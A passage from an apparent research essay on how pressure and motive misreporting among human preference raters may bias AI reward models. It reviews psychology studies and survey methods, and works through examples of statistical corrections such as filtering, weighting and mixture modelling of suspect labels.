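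The researchers attribute the increase in prejudice to reactance, a tendency to defy people who threaten one's freedom to choose. Raters might react the same way. If a vendor lectures its staff about sensitivity, an irritated rater may begin to favour the blunter of two answers. Pressure would have influenced her labels, but she would truthfully say that she felt neither fear nor guilt about them. The standard list of motives has no category for defiance, so a questionnaire for raters would need to add an item such as "Because I am tired of being told what to prefer".

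### Flattering reports of motives

A statement about one's motives is itself an answer given to somebody, and raters would be giving it to the company that pays them.

Antin and Shaw's 2012 list experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk covered workers in the United States and India, and found that the American workers overstated their motives. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, and some people's list has one extra statement, such as that they work on the site for fun. The difference between the two groups' averages shows how common the added motive is, without any worker having to admit to it. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.4, about half the workers would have the motive. If 70% claimed it when asked directly, the direct answers would overstate it by 20 percentage points.

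The study examined money, fun, killing time and a sense of purpose as motives. The American workers exaggerated money more than any other motive, so people do not always try to look high-minded. The Indian workers understated fun and killing time, and greatly overstated a sense of purpose.

These differences would matter to a developer who filters labels by motive and has raters in both countries. The filter would favour a sense of purpose, which is an autonomous motive, over money, which is a controlled one. If raters misreported their reasons for each label in the same way, the filter could discard more American labels and fewer Indian ones merely because the two groups present themselves differently. The developer could not correct individual scores, because a list experiment estimates the bias of a whole group and does not reveal who exaggerated.

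The study is limited as evidence about labels because its questions were about why people worked on the site, and its four motives did not include fear or guilt. A survey could ask raters about fear, but even honest raters may stop admitting to it once they suspect that doing so gets their labels thrown away.

### Scales for detecting flattery

Psychologists have tried for decades to detect people who give answers that make themselves look good. They usually use a social desirability scale, a list of statements about virtues that hardly anyone has, such as "I don't gossip about other people's business". Someone who claims many of these virtues is supposedly describing themselves too favorably, so researchers can discount their other answers. If these scales worked, a developer could give one to raters alongside the motive questions and trust the motives reported by those with low scores.

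Some people really don't gossip, so a high score might come from a liar or from an unusually upright person. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, looked for evidence of which it usually is. They combined 41 samples, totaling 8,980 people, who had completed one of these scales and also played economic games such as the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another. They reasoned that scores would correlate positively with generosity if high scorers were mostly upright, and negatively if they were mostly exaggerating, because exaggerators would fail to live up to their claims.

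The correlation was 0.04 after correction for measurement error. It was 0.07 when the money was imaginary and 0.02 when it was real. One would expect this difference if some high scorers were generous only when it cost them nothing, but both correlations are tiny. Playing online, where people are more anonymous, made no significant difference.

Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales measure neither exaggeration nor virtue cleanly, and that researchers should stop using them. Their case is stronger against virtue than against exaggeration, because a correlation near zero would also appear if the scales measured pure exaggeration and people who exaggerate were about as generous as everyone else. The result does show that a high score is almost useless for predicting how someone will behave in these games.

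In 2016 Brian Connelly and Luye Chang tested the scales another way, by comparing people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by people who knew them. According to Lanz and colleagues, this meta-analysis found that scores on one widely used scale contained some distortion but more real personality. Acquaintances also tend to be kind, so agreement between the two descriptions may partly reflect shared flattery. In a 2019 study by Müller and Moshagen, people played the dictator game for both imaginary and real money. Those with higher social desirability scores showed a bigger gap between their imaginary and real generosity, which suggests exaggeration, but they were also less likely to cheat in another task, which suggests honesty.

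None of this counts directly against motive scales, on which people report their reasons, because they don't rely on inferring dishonesty from improbable claims as social desirability scales do. Students with mainly external motives also did change their answers in public when Plant and colleagues tested them. But the failure of the older scales removes a common check on motive scales. Plant and Devine argued that their scales were valid partly because scores didn't correlate with social desirability measures. If those measures don't reliably detect exaggeration, the lack of a correlation can't show that people reported their motives honestly.

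A developer who used a social desirability scale to correct motive scores might even make them worse. Suppose two raters say they rejected a racist joke because they think such jokes are wrong, and one of them also claims never to gossip or break a rule. The correction would discount her explanation, but Connelly and Chang's evidence suggests she is at least as likely to be conscientious as to be trying to make a good impression. If she is conscientious, the developer would be discounting the kind of conviction they most want to keep.

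### Tasks misremembered as chosen

People who exaggerate still have some idea of their motives. More awkwardly, some people may adopt another person's wishes and sincerely believe that they had them all along. Baumann and Kuhl (2003), in *Self-Infiltration*, give the example of a law student who would have loved to be a musician but has mistaken her parents' hopes for her own. If asked why she studies law, she might describe a personal goal.

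Psychologists call this self-infiltration. Baumann, Kuhl and Kazén (2005), in *Left-Hemispheric Activation and Self-Infiltration*, distinguish it from ordinary introjection, in which a person knows that a goal came from someone else. A motive questionnaire might detect ordinary introjection, since the person can report feeling guilty or pushed, but it would miss self-infiltration, just as it would miss the rater who has come to dislike jokes without knowing why.

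In 1994, Julius Kuhl and Miguel Kazén devised a way to study, without asking people about their motives, whether they mistake someone else's wishes for their own. Participants played a secretary and picked nine chores to do later from a list of 27, such as sharpening pencils or sorting letters. The experimenter, playing the boss, assigned them nine more, and the last nine were left over. In a surprise memory test, participants then had to say where each chore had come from. Kuhl and Kazén compared how many assigned chores and how many leftover chores people misremembered as their own choice. Ordinary forgetting accounts for the errors on leftover chores, so only a higher number of errors on assigned chores suggests that people have confused the boss's wishes with their own.

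People may misremember an assigned chore as their own choice because they like it. Someone who enjoys sorting letters might well have picked that chore, so the mistake would show healthy agreement with the boss. Baumann and Kuhl therefore asked participants at the start to rate how attractive each chore was, and looked for the effect only among the unattractive ones. This precaution was necessary because people in their first study falsely remembered choosing 36.3% of the attractive chores that they had not chosen, but only 14.9% of the unattractive ones.

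That study involved 63 students and the second involved 32 people. Baumann and Kuhl expected the effect only in people who were sad and had difficulty shaking off bad feelings. They identified people with this difficulty using a questionnaire, which includes an item on whether being told their work is completely unsatisfactory leaves them feeling paralysed. In the first study they measured how sad the students already were. In the second they showed people either a report about a Romanian orphanage or Mr. Bean sketches. The table gives the percentage of unattractive chores that people with this difficulty wrongly remembered choosing.

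| Study and mood | Assigned by the boss | Leftover |
|---|---|---|
| First study, sadder students | 19.2% | 9.0% |
| First study, less sad students | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| Second study, orphanage film | 28.1% | 14.6% |
| Second study, comic film | 22.9% | 30.2% |

In both studies, sad participants who coped poorly with bad feelings claimed to have chosen significantly more of the assigned chores than of the leftover ones. They were not just confused about where chores had come from, since they were not unusually prone to the opposite mistake of remembering their own choices as assignments. Participants who coped well did not show this bias toward assigned chores in either mood. In the first study, people who coped poorly also kept thinking about the unattractive chores the boss had given them while they were supposed to be reading a text about yoga. Baumann and Kuhl take this as a sign that the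 chores still conflicted with what these people wanted.

The effect is less impressive in absolute numbers. In the first study it comes from 13 people, each with six unattractive chores of each kind, so the difference is about 0.6 of a chore per person. In the second it comes from eight people. The leftover chores also account for much of the difference between moods in that study. After the sad film, people claimed only five percentage points more of the assigned chores than after the comic one, but 16 points fewer of the leftovers. Sadness may have made them more reluctant to claim chores that nobody had mentioned, either instead of making them adopt the boss's wishes or in addition to it.

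In the second study, participants saw the film after they had picked their own chores and been assigned the boss's, just before the memory test. The film could have changed how they remembered the assignment, but not how they had felt about it at the time. This would be a reason to ask raters about a label immediately. A rater who explains Monday's choices on Friday, when she is having a bad day, might sincerely claim that a choice was her own when she had made it to satisfy a reviewer.

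Later work has not shown that self-infiltration is common. In two more studies by Baumann and colleagues, it appeared after people squeezed a soft ball with the right hand, which the researchers used to activate the left half of the brain, and disappeared after they squeezed it with the left hand. Quirin, Kerber and colleagues (2022), in *Not the Master of Your Volitional Mind?*, ran the chore experiment with 17 men and scanned their brains during the memory test. The men showed no self-infiltration on average, since they wrongly remembered choosing 7.8 of the 24 chores that a simulated boss had assigned and 7.8 of the 24 leftover chores.

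Some of the men did claim more assigned chores than leftovers, and they tended to be the ones who dwell on bad experiences. The correlation was 0.52, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.79, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent. The men who claimed more assigned chores also showed less activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex, an area that Quirin and colleagues associate with knowing one's own goals. Scans of 17 participants can hardly show what the memory errors mean. Kuhl co-authored all of these studies, so independent laboratories still need to test the method.

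Forgetting who assigned a chore is also different from endorsing it. A person may wrongly remember choosing to sharpen pencils and still not think that sharp pencils matter. No study in this group asked participants whether they valued the chores they had misremembered, so we can only infer that self-infiltrated raters would report identified motives. That is plausible for people like the law student, whose whole account of herself has adapted to someone else's wishes, but more doubtful for a rater who has judged two summaries and will soon forget both.

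If it happens to raters, it probably happens to those who take rejection hardest, who may also be the most affected by pressure. A motive questionnaire would then miss pressure more often than it wrongly indicated it. Raters have little reason to invent an admission that they chose an answer to please a reviewer, so such an admission deserves some weight. But those who report no pressure may have felt none, may be hiding it, or may no longer recognise it.

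Elisabeth, the worker at the Argentine image-labelling firm who decided that she had been wrong all along, could belong to the last group. The client may have persuaded her with a better reading of the images, or she may have absorbed its view because disagreeing had become uncomfortable. Either way, she would probably give the same sincere explanation of her labels. To tell the two apart, someone would have to see how she labels similar images when no client will correct her.

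## Detecting pressure by experiment

A developer who doubts what raters say about their motives can vary the pressure and see whether the labels change. For example, researchers can randomly assign raters to work either observed by a reviewer or unobserved. The two groups hold the same opinions on average, so if the observed group picks the cautious answer more often, being observed caused the difference. Because the comparison doesn't rely on raters' own accounts, it can reveal pressure they haven't noticed or won't admit. It can't detect a client's view that raters have absorbed and apply even when unobserved.

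### Private and observed labelling

The researchers first choose contested pairs in which raters can easily guess the wanted answer, such as the two answers about the father's cancer. Both groups see the same pairs for the same pay. The observed raters learn that a reviewer will see every choice beside their name. The private raters learn that nobody will connect a choice with them, and that no choice can affect their pay or future work. The estimated effect of observation is the difference between the shares choosing the cautious answer:

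$$\hat\tau = \hat p_{\text{observed}} - \hat p_{\text{private}}$$

Suppose 60% of labels are cautious when raters are observed and 52% are cautious when they are not, so observation adds 8 percentage points. If pressure never pushes anyone towards bluntness, 8 of every 60 cautious labels in the observed group are pressured, or about 13%. If pressure moves 15 raters in 100 towards caution and 7 away from it, the difference is still 8 points, but 15 of every 60 cautious labels are pressured. The researchers cannot tell which labels are pressured in either case, because each rater worked in only one condition.

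Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran a field experiment close to this design. He hired 450 data workers on the freelance platform Upwork to classify images, and they could switch their answers to an AI's suggestion. An HR specialist's ratings helped decide who would be invited back at double pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy, and for some workers also saw how often they had switched. Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when this was private and 26.2% when it was visible, with accuracy of 79.1% and 76.4% respectively.

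The workers knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their good record did not reduce the effect. Their worry had some basis, since workers whom Almog later rehired as evaluators penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

People can have such worries even when their pay is not at risk. In Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half expected the caller to review their use of the AI as well. They used the AI's suggestions 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, although the review could not affect their earnings. A private condition for raters should therefore remove observers as well as penalties.

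Both tasks had correct answers, and the workers were deciding whether to trust an AI rather than choosing between its answers. The percentages therefore don't apply to preference labels, but one of Almog's checks can be adapted for them. The observed workers on Upwork spent about 10% longer on their first choices without becoming more accurate, so a change in care did not explain the result. Researchers studying preferences could include pairs in which one answer contains a plain error. If raters miss more of these errors when working in private, carelessness may explain part of the shift.

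Raters also have to believe the promise of privacy. Someone who had to install monitoring software to get the job may reasonably doubt it. If both groups feel watched, the experiment will underestimate the pressure.

### Removing the agreement bonus

Researchers can vary how they pay raters from task to task. Suppose raters normally earn 10 cents for matching a colleague and do so 70% of the time. On a random share of tasks, researchers instead offer a flat 7 cents, which keeps average earnings the same. A rater who prefers a blunt answer but chose a cautious one for the bonus no longer earns more by conforming. Because every rater works under both rules, researchers can compare each rater's choices under one rule with her choices under the other, so differences in taste between raters cancel out.

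This comparison fails if habits formed under one rule persist under the other. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people rejected more unfair offers when their choices would train an AI. They continued to do so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Raters used to predicting their colleagues may likewise keep doing so on flat-rate tasks. Assigning long blocks of each kind of task in random order would help, because the researchers could look separately at raters who began without the bonus.

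The same experiments also show that a change in people's choices is not enough to establish why they changed. The team did not ask participants for their reasons, and Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested that participants might just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

No published experiment appears to have removed an agreement bonus at random from preference tasks. The nearest work is on effort. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied bonuses for passing hidden test questions and ran incentive experiments with people on the research platform Prolific. The test questions revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks did. In one of the team's models, a rater either judges a pair properly or picks at random, so poor work moves the share of choices for each response towards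 50–50. Fear pushes the shares in one direction, so this model doesn't describe a frightened rater. The team recommends test questions with nearly certain answers, which would also help researchers separate carelessness from pressure.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring whether raters agree with themselves. A bonus based on self-agreement would not reward raters for matching their colleagues, but a rater who always deferred to the client would still earn it.

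### Hints in both directions

Where researchers can't remove a pressure, they can add to it. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this to find limits on what people would choose if they were not trying to please anyone. For preference labels, one group would read, "We expect raters who see these instructions to choose the cautious answer more often than they normally would." Another group would read the same sentence with "less often". Both sentences are honest, because the researchers do expect each group to respond to what it reads. If $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are the resulting shares of cautious choices and $p^{*}$ is the share without pressure, then

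$$p^{-} \le p^{*} \le p^{+}.$$

This holds only if people, on balance, follow the hints and the hints are at least as strong as the pressure already present. The second condition is doubtful for paid raters. Suppose half would choose the cautious answer freely, but months of corrections have raised the share to 70%. A one-sentence hint against the cautious answer might lower the share to 64%, and a hint in favour might raise it to 73%. That range would exclude the true figure of 50%. Stronger wording, such as asking for a favour, widens the range, but researchers cannot check directly whether it is wide enough because they never observe the unpressured choice.

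De Quidt and colleagues also gave some people the same task twice, adding an explicit request for a favour the second time. About 65% moved as asked, 30% did not move and 5% did the opposite. This version gives some information about individuals, but it suits sliders better than pairwise labels. A rater who has already picked the cautious answer can't move further towards it, and some raters change their minds on a second look anyway. Researchers would need many pairs from each rater and a comparison group that repeats them without the request. They would then learn who obeys an explicit request, but not which earlier labels were responses to an unspoken one.

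### Questions that hide the answer

If raters distrust a promise of privacy, researchers can ask an indirect question whose answer doesn't expose any one person. Zhou (2019) cites a survey in which a direct question about an anti-abortion ballot measure in Mississippi underestimated the known "No" vote by more than 20 percentage points.

A list experiment, the method Antin and Shaw used to study crowdworkers' motives, could also recover opinions about a pair of answers. For the two answers about the father's cancer, every rater's list might contain harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot this week", and a random half of the raters would also see "The blunt answer is better". The estimated share who agree with the extra statement is the difference in mean counts between the long and short lists:

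$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{long}} - \bar Y_{\text{short}}$$

If the means are 1.98 and 1.50, about 48% of raters prefer the blunt answer. If only 40% choose it openly, the gap suggests that pressure lowers the open figure by 8 points. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others. If every statement is true for a rater, her count reveals her preference.

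The main weakness of a list experiment is imprecision. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculates that with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment has a typical standard error of 4.1 percentage points, against 1.1 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 28,000 respondents. According to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is closer to the truth on average only if the bias in direct answers exceeds 5.6 points. Giving everyone two lists, only one of which includes the extra statement, roughly halves the variance. Even so, the method is practical only for a few pairs that thousands of raters judge, whereas a typical preference dataset contains thousands of pairs with a few labels each.

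A list hides the answer from a reviewer but not from the rater herself. Blair and colleagues therefore don't expect it to remove biases that come from self-image, which would include much of introjected regulation. It may work better against biases that come from fear of other people. In a Kenyan survey they describe, direct and list questions gave similar estimates of how many voters had received money from politicians. But far fewer people admitted directly that the money had influenced their vote than the list questions implied. Raters may similarly acknowledge that a reviewer checks their work but deny that this affects their choices.

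Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, fits pairwise labels more naturally. His original device was a spinner that pointed to one letter with probability $P$ and to another the rest of the time, as *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) describes. A rater at home could use two coins. If both land heads, she reports the answer she likes less, and otherwise she reports her real choice, so $P = 0.75$. A reviewer who sees a blunt label can't know whether she meant it. If $\pi$ is the share who really prefer the cautious answer and $\varphi$ the share who report it, then

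$$\varphi = P\pi + (1-P)(1-\pi), \qquad \hat\pi = \frac{\hat\varphi - (1-P)}{2P-1}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{n(2P-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of raters. A reported share of 55% implies a true share of 60%. The variance is about four times that of honest open labels. A single coin would not work, because with $P = 0.5$ the reports contain no information about preferences.

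Some raters may refuse to report an answer that looks bad, even when the coin flips require it. If 10% always report the cautious answer, the reported share rises from 55% to 59.5% and the estimate from 60% to 69%. A little disobedience therefore produces a large error in the same direction as the pressure. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) present designs that rest on weaker assumptions and note that researchers have seldom applied the technique.

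### Asking raters to predict one another

Raters may be more candid about their colleagues than about themselves, so researchers could ask what percentage of other raters would choose the blunt answer if nobody checked their work. If most raters choose the cautious answer but predict that their colleagues would privately prefer the blunt one, the group may be conforming. But people who work alone at home know little about their colleagues, so their predictions may be guesses. The wording also matters, because raters asked only what others *would label* may include the effects of pressure in their predictions.

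The economist Drazen Prelec turned such predictions into a payment scheme in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of raters will give each answer. If she chooses answer $k$, her score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j},$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share who choose answer $j$, $y_j$ is her prediction of that share, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for her answer, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The second term rewards accurate predictions. The first rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% choose the blunt answer but the average prediction was 20%, choosing it earns $\ln(30/20)$, or 0.41. Choosing the cautious answer, with a share of 70% and an average prediction of 80%, earns −0.13. An agreement bonus would have favoured the cautious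 answer.

Honest answers earn more because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who prefers bluntness should therefore expect it to be more popular than the average rater predicts. The argument requires many raters who share the same background beliefs, expect one another to answer honestly and want the payment. A bonus of a few cents won't persuade someone who thinks a label favouring bluntness puts her contract at risk, and it doesn't reduce pressure from guilt. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly on questions about what people recognised, so its results give little indication of how the method would work on contested judgements.

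Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment for pairwise comparisons that requires no predictions from raters. Suppose a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$. Other raters compare each of these with a third answer, $C$. She earns the most if one of them prefers $C$ to $B$ and another prefers $A$ to $C$, since both results suggest that $A$ is good and $B$ is poor. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if raters have no reason to favour either answer before reading them, and if preferences are consistent enough across the three comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry model guarantees.

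A strong norm among raters breaks that last condition. If everyone chose whichever answer looked more cautious, their choices would be perfectly consistent. Under the payment formula, they would earn at least as much as honest raters, whose tastes are noisier. The scheme discourages careless or random answers but offers little protection against a shared guess about what the client wants.

### Precision and burden

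For two groups of equal size, the number of independent labels needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For a fall from 60% to 52%, the formula gives about 600. The next table applies the same calculation to the other methods. The figure for the list experiment uses the average properties of lists in Blair and colleagues' collection.

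| Method | Needed to detect an 8-point difference | Extra work for the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Private against observed labels | 600 labels per group | None |
| Tasks with and without the bonus | At most about 600 labels per condition, if habits don't carry over | Noticing the pay rule |
| Hints in both directions | 600 labels per group | Reading one sentence |
| Two-coin randomised response against open labels | 1,500 labels per group | Two coin tosses per label |
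| List experiment against open labels | 4,400 people per group | Several statements per pair |
| Truth serum | Depends on raters' predictions | One prediction per pair |
| Motive questionnaire | Measures no shift in labels | One to six ratings per label |

Experiments that change the raters' conditions are the cheapest way to find out whether pressure affects labels on a subject. Only the questionnaire scores each label individually, and its scores are noisy. A developer who wants to filter individual labels would still need such scores, and could use an experiment to check whether they are valid.

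### Testing a motive scale

To test a scale, researchers would ask raters about their motives on contested subjects before the experiment starts, since the pressure might otherwise change the answers. They would divide the raters into high and low scorers on controlled motivation and randomly assign half of each group to private labelling and half to observed labelling. If the scale works, observation should move high scorers more. The test is whether the following difference is above zero:

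$$D = (p_{\text{high, observed}} - p_{\text{high, private}}) - (p_{\text{low, observed}} - p_{\text{low, private}})$$

Suppose that high scorers choose the cautious answer 60% of the time when observed and 52% in private, while low scorers choose it 60% of the time in both conditions. $D$ is then 8 percentage points. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,200 independent labels in each of the four cells, or 4,800 in total. The sample has to be this large because $D$ combines the uncertainty of four shares. Plant and colleagues' comparison of public and private stereotyping had the same structure but was far smaller.

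Labels from one rater are not independent, since someone who likes caution in one pair will probably like it in the next. With $m$ labels per rater and correlation $\rho$ between them, researchers must multiply the required number of labels by $1+(m-1)\rho$. If each rater supplies 20 labels and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The simple comparison then takes 1,740 labels per group, and the test of the scale takes 3,480 per cell, from about 700 raters in total. Having each rater work in both conditions would reduce these numbers but might allow habits to carry over from one condition to the other.

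High scorers might also shift more simply because their opinions are weaker, since mild pressure mostly changes close calls. The scale would then seem to detect pressure when it is really detecting indecision. To rule this out, researchers should first record in private how strongly raters prefer one answer, then compare high and low scorers whose preferences are about equally strong.

If neither group shifts, the study provides no evidence about the scale, because there may have been no pressure to detect. An extra group that receives an explicit hint would show whether the labels can change at all. If both groups shift by the same amount, the scale gives no information beyond the fact that the subject is contested.

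A positive result would justify checking high scorers' labels on that subject, but not discarding any particular label. Testing whether the scores work for single labels requires a second round. Raters would explain each choice while working under normal review, then judge the same pairs again some weeks later, either in private or under observation, assigned at random. Suppose raters working in private reverse 30% of the choices they had attributed to fear or guilt, while observed raters reverse only 10%. The 10% reflects ordinary changes of mind, so privacy accounts for the other 20 points. If choices attributed to conviction reverse equally often in both conditions, the scores distinguish between labels as well as between people. Even then, a high score would only raise the probability that a label was given under pressure.

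Such studies are affordable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay about $15 an hour. At that rate and two minutes per comparison, the 13,920 labels needed to test a scale would cost about $7,000 in raters' pay, or 1.4% of a small $500,000 labelling contract. A study of doctors judging medical answers would cost several times as much.

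## Removing, weighting or modelling suspect labels

A developer with a well-tested motive score still has to decide whether to delete the doubtful labels, give them less weight in training, or include the pressure in the formula that describes how raters choose. Each treatment depends on an assumption about sincere raters who happen to have high scores. If that assumption is wrong, the reward model can end up further from raters' preferences than with no treatment.

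### Deleting labels above a cut-off

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare the two answers about the father's cancer, the blunt answer A and the cautious answer B. 800 raters choose sincerely, and 60% of them prefer A. The other 200 choose B because they think the reviewer wants it. Without that pressure, 40% of them would have chosen B anyway. Nobody can tell which raters these are, and for simplicity the example counts all 200 labels as pressured.

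The true difference in reward is ln(60/40), or 0.405 in favour of A. But the developer sees 480 labels for A and 520 for B. The best-fitting difference is therefore ln(480/520), or −0.080, and the reward model learns a slight preference for B, the cautious answer.

The developer now asks each rater about her motives and deletes every label whose score for controlled motives exceeds a cut-off. Suppose this test flags 60% of pressured labels (a sensitivity of 0.6) and passes 70% of sincere ones (a specificity of 0.7). Both figures are invented, because nobody appears to have measured them for preference labels. The test flags 120 pressured labels and 240 sincere ones, so two-thirds of the deleted labels are sincere, largely because there were four times as many sincere labels to begin with.

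If the false alarms are equally common among sincere raters who chose A and those who chose B, 52.5% of the remaining 640 labels favour A, and the estimated difference is 0.100. The filter now ranks the answers correctly and removes over a third of the error, but it discards 36% of the data.

False alarms are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Because guilt often accompanies conviction, a rater who sincerely prefers the cautious answer may well report that she would have felt guilty choosing the blunt one. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of the sincere raters who chose A and 60% of those who chose B. It still produces 240 false alarms, but now 67.5% of the remaining labels favour A and the estimated difference is 0.731. This estimate is too high by about as much as the previous one was too low. Among labels for B, the test flags 60% of both the pressured and the sincere ones, so it detects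 caution without distinguishing fear from conviction.

A badly worded question could cause the opposite problem. A rater who defies a reviewer has more to worry about than one who complies. If the questionnaire asks how worried she felt, rather than whether she chose out of worry, it may mostly flag people who chose A. The table compares these possibilities.

| False alarms | Sincere A labels deleted | Sincere B labels deleted | Share for A | Estimated difference |
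|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 48.0% | −0.080 |
| Evenly spread | 144 | 96 | 52.5% | 0.100 |
| Mostly among B | 48 | 192 | 67.5% | 0.731 |
| Mostly among A | 192 | 48 | 45.0% | −0.201 |
| True preference | | | 60.0% | 0.405 |

All three filters have the same sensitivity and specificity, so a developer who knew only those two figures could not tell which row applied. The developer would also need the false-alarm rate for each answer.

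Since the reviewer pushes nobody towards A in this example, the developer might delete only the flagged labels for B. With evenly spread false alarms, this gives an estimate of 0.457, close to the truth. But a test that flagged 40% of all labels at random would do slightly better, at 0.431, because deleting labels on one side always raises the other side's share. The improvement comes from the developer's belief about the direction of the pressure, and a developer whose belief was wrong would think the result looked just as good.

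Researchers already use cut-offs to delete labels for reasons unrelated to raters' motives. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained an initial reward model, used it to estimate the preference difference for each pair, and dropped the pairs with the smallest differences. This removes close calls, which are also the labels that mild pressure changes most easily. It would probably drop the cancer pair, whose estimated difference is only −0.080. But if half the raters had been pressured, only 30% of labels would favour A and the estimate would be −0.85. The pair would then look like a clear preference for caution and might well be kept.

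### Whose opinions a cut-off removes

A cut-off can also change the mix of countries among the remaining raters. Posch and colleagues' survey of crowdworkers in ten countries allows a rough estimate of this effect. On the seven-point scale for introjected regulation, workers in the United States averaged 1.58 (SD 1.12) and workers in Russia averaged 2.83 (SD 1.68). If the scores followed a normal distribution, a cut-off of 3 would exclude about 10% of the Americans and 46% of the Russians, so a project that began with 500 raters from each country would keep about 450 Americans and 270 Russians. The same calculation gives exclusion rates of about 15% for Germany, 22% for the Philippines and 33% for India.

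These percentages are approximate because the scores are skewed. A normal curve with the American average and spread would put 30% of workers below 1, the lowest possible score. The scale concerns the work in general, so the scores don't show that Russian workers feel guilty about 46% of their labels, or about any of them.

Posch, Bleier and colleagues (2017), in *A Cross-Country Comparison of Crowdworker Motivations*, report that introjection was higher in all nine other countries than in the United States. A cut-off on introjection scores that seemed lenient in a trial with American raters could therefore be severe elsewhere. Part of the difference may come from how people answer questionnaires. People in different countries with the same underlying motivation rated some items differently, including one of the three introjection items. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated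 average introjection at 1.62 for the United States and 2.76 for Russia, so most of the gap remained. They advise comparing countries by these adjusted averages, but a simple cut-off would use each person's raw score.

The developer could instead delete the same share of labels in each country, such as the highest-scoring 20%. That would preserve the balance between countries, but it would be right only if pressure were equally common in all of them. Workers in the poorer countries also reported more social pressure, and some may have more to fear from a rejected label. Compared with a common cut-off, deleting equal shares would leave more of their pressured labels in the data but remove fewer of their sincere ones. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which error is larger.

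### Giving suspect labels less weight

A less drastic treatment multiplies each label's penalty in the Bradley–Terry formula by a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

A weight of 1 leaves the label unchanged, and a weight of 0 deletes it. When many raters judge the same pair, the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of labels favouring A to the total weight of labels favouring B.

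Halving the weight of every flagged label limits both the benefit and the damage of deleting them. With evenly spread false alarms, the weighted totals are 408 for A and 412 for B, so the estimate is −0.010, which is worse than deletion's 0.100. But when the false alarms fall mostly on people who chose B, the estimate is 0.225, much closer to the truth than deletion's 0.731. A developer who doesn't know where the false alarms fall has some reason to prefer weighting.

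One natural weight for a label is the probability that it is sincere, given its score. In the example with evenly spread false alarms, 240 of the 360 flagged labels are sincere, as are 560 of the 640 others, so the weights are 0.67 and 0.875. The resulting estimate is −0.050, hardly better than doing nothing, because the weights don't depend on which answer the rater chose. They discount labels for A, although none of those is pressured.

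The right weights depend on both the score and the choice. Every label for A should count in full. Of the 216 flagged labels for B, 96 are sincere, so each should count as 0.44. Of the 304 unflagged labels for B, 224 are sincere, so each should count as 0.74. The totals are then 480 for A and 320 for B, which gives the true difference of 0.405. But the developer could calculate these weights only if it already knew how many labels were pressured and in which direction.

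A developer might avoid that calculation by choosing weights according to their results. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies weights to the Bradley–Terry penalty when training specialised reward models on data from many sources. A developer could adapt this method by collecting a small set of labels in private, then weighting the rest of the data so that the reward model predicts the private labels well. The private labels would then determine how much a high motive score should affect a label's weight.

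### Modelling the norm

The most explicit treatment assumes that each label comes from one of two processes. With probability $\lambda$, the rater follows a norm about which answer is right. Otherwise, she follows her own preference. The probability that she chooses A is then

$$P(A \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\,\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) + \lambda q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that someone following the norm chooses A. Statisticians call this a mixture. For each label, training uses a penalty of $-\log P(A\mid x)$ if the rater chose A and $-\log(1-P(A\mid x))$ if she chose B. The developer can let $\lambda$ vary with the rater's motive score, the subject or the working conditions.

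In the example, the norm always favours B, so $q=0$. If the developer knows that $\lambda=0.2$, it can divide the observed 48% by 0.8 to recover the sincere 60%, which gives the true difference of 0.405. It doesn't have to delete any labels or decide which ones were pressured.

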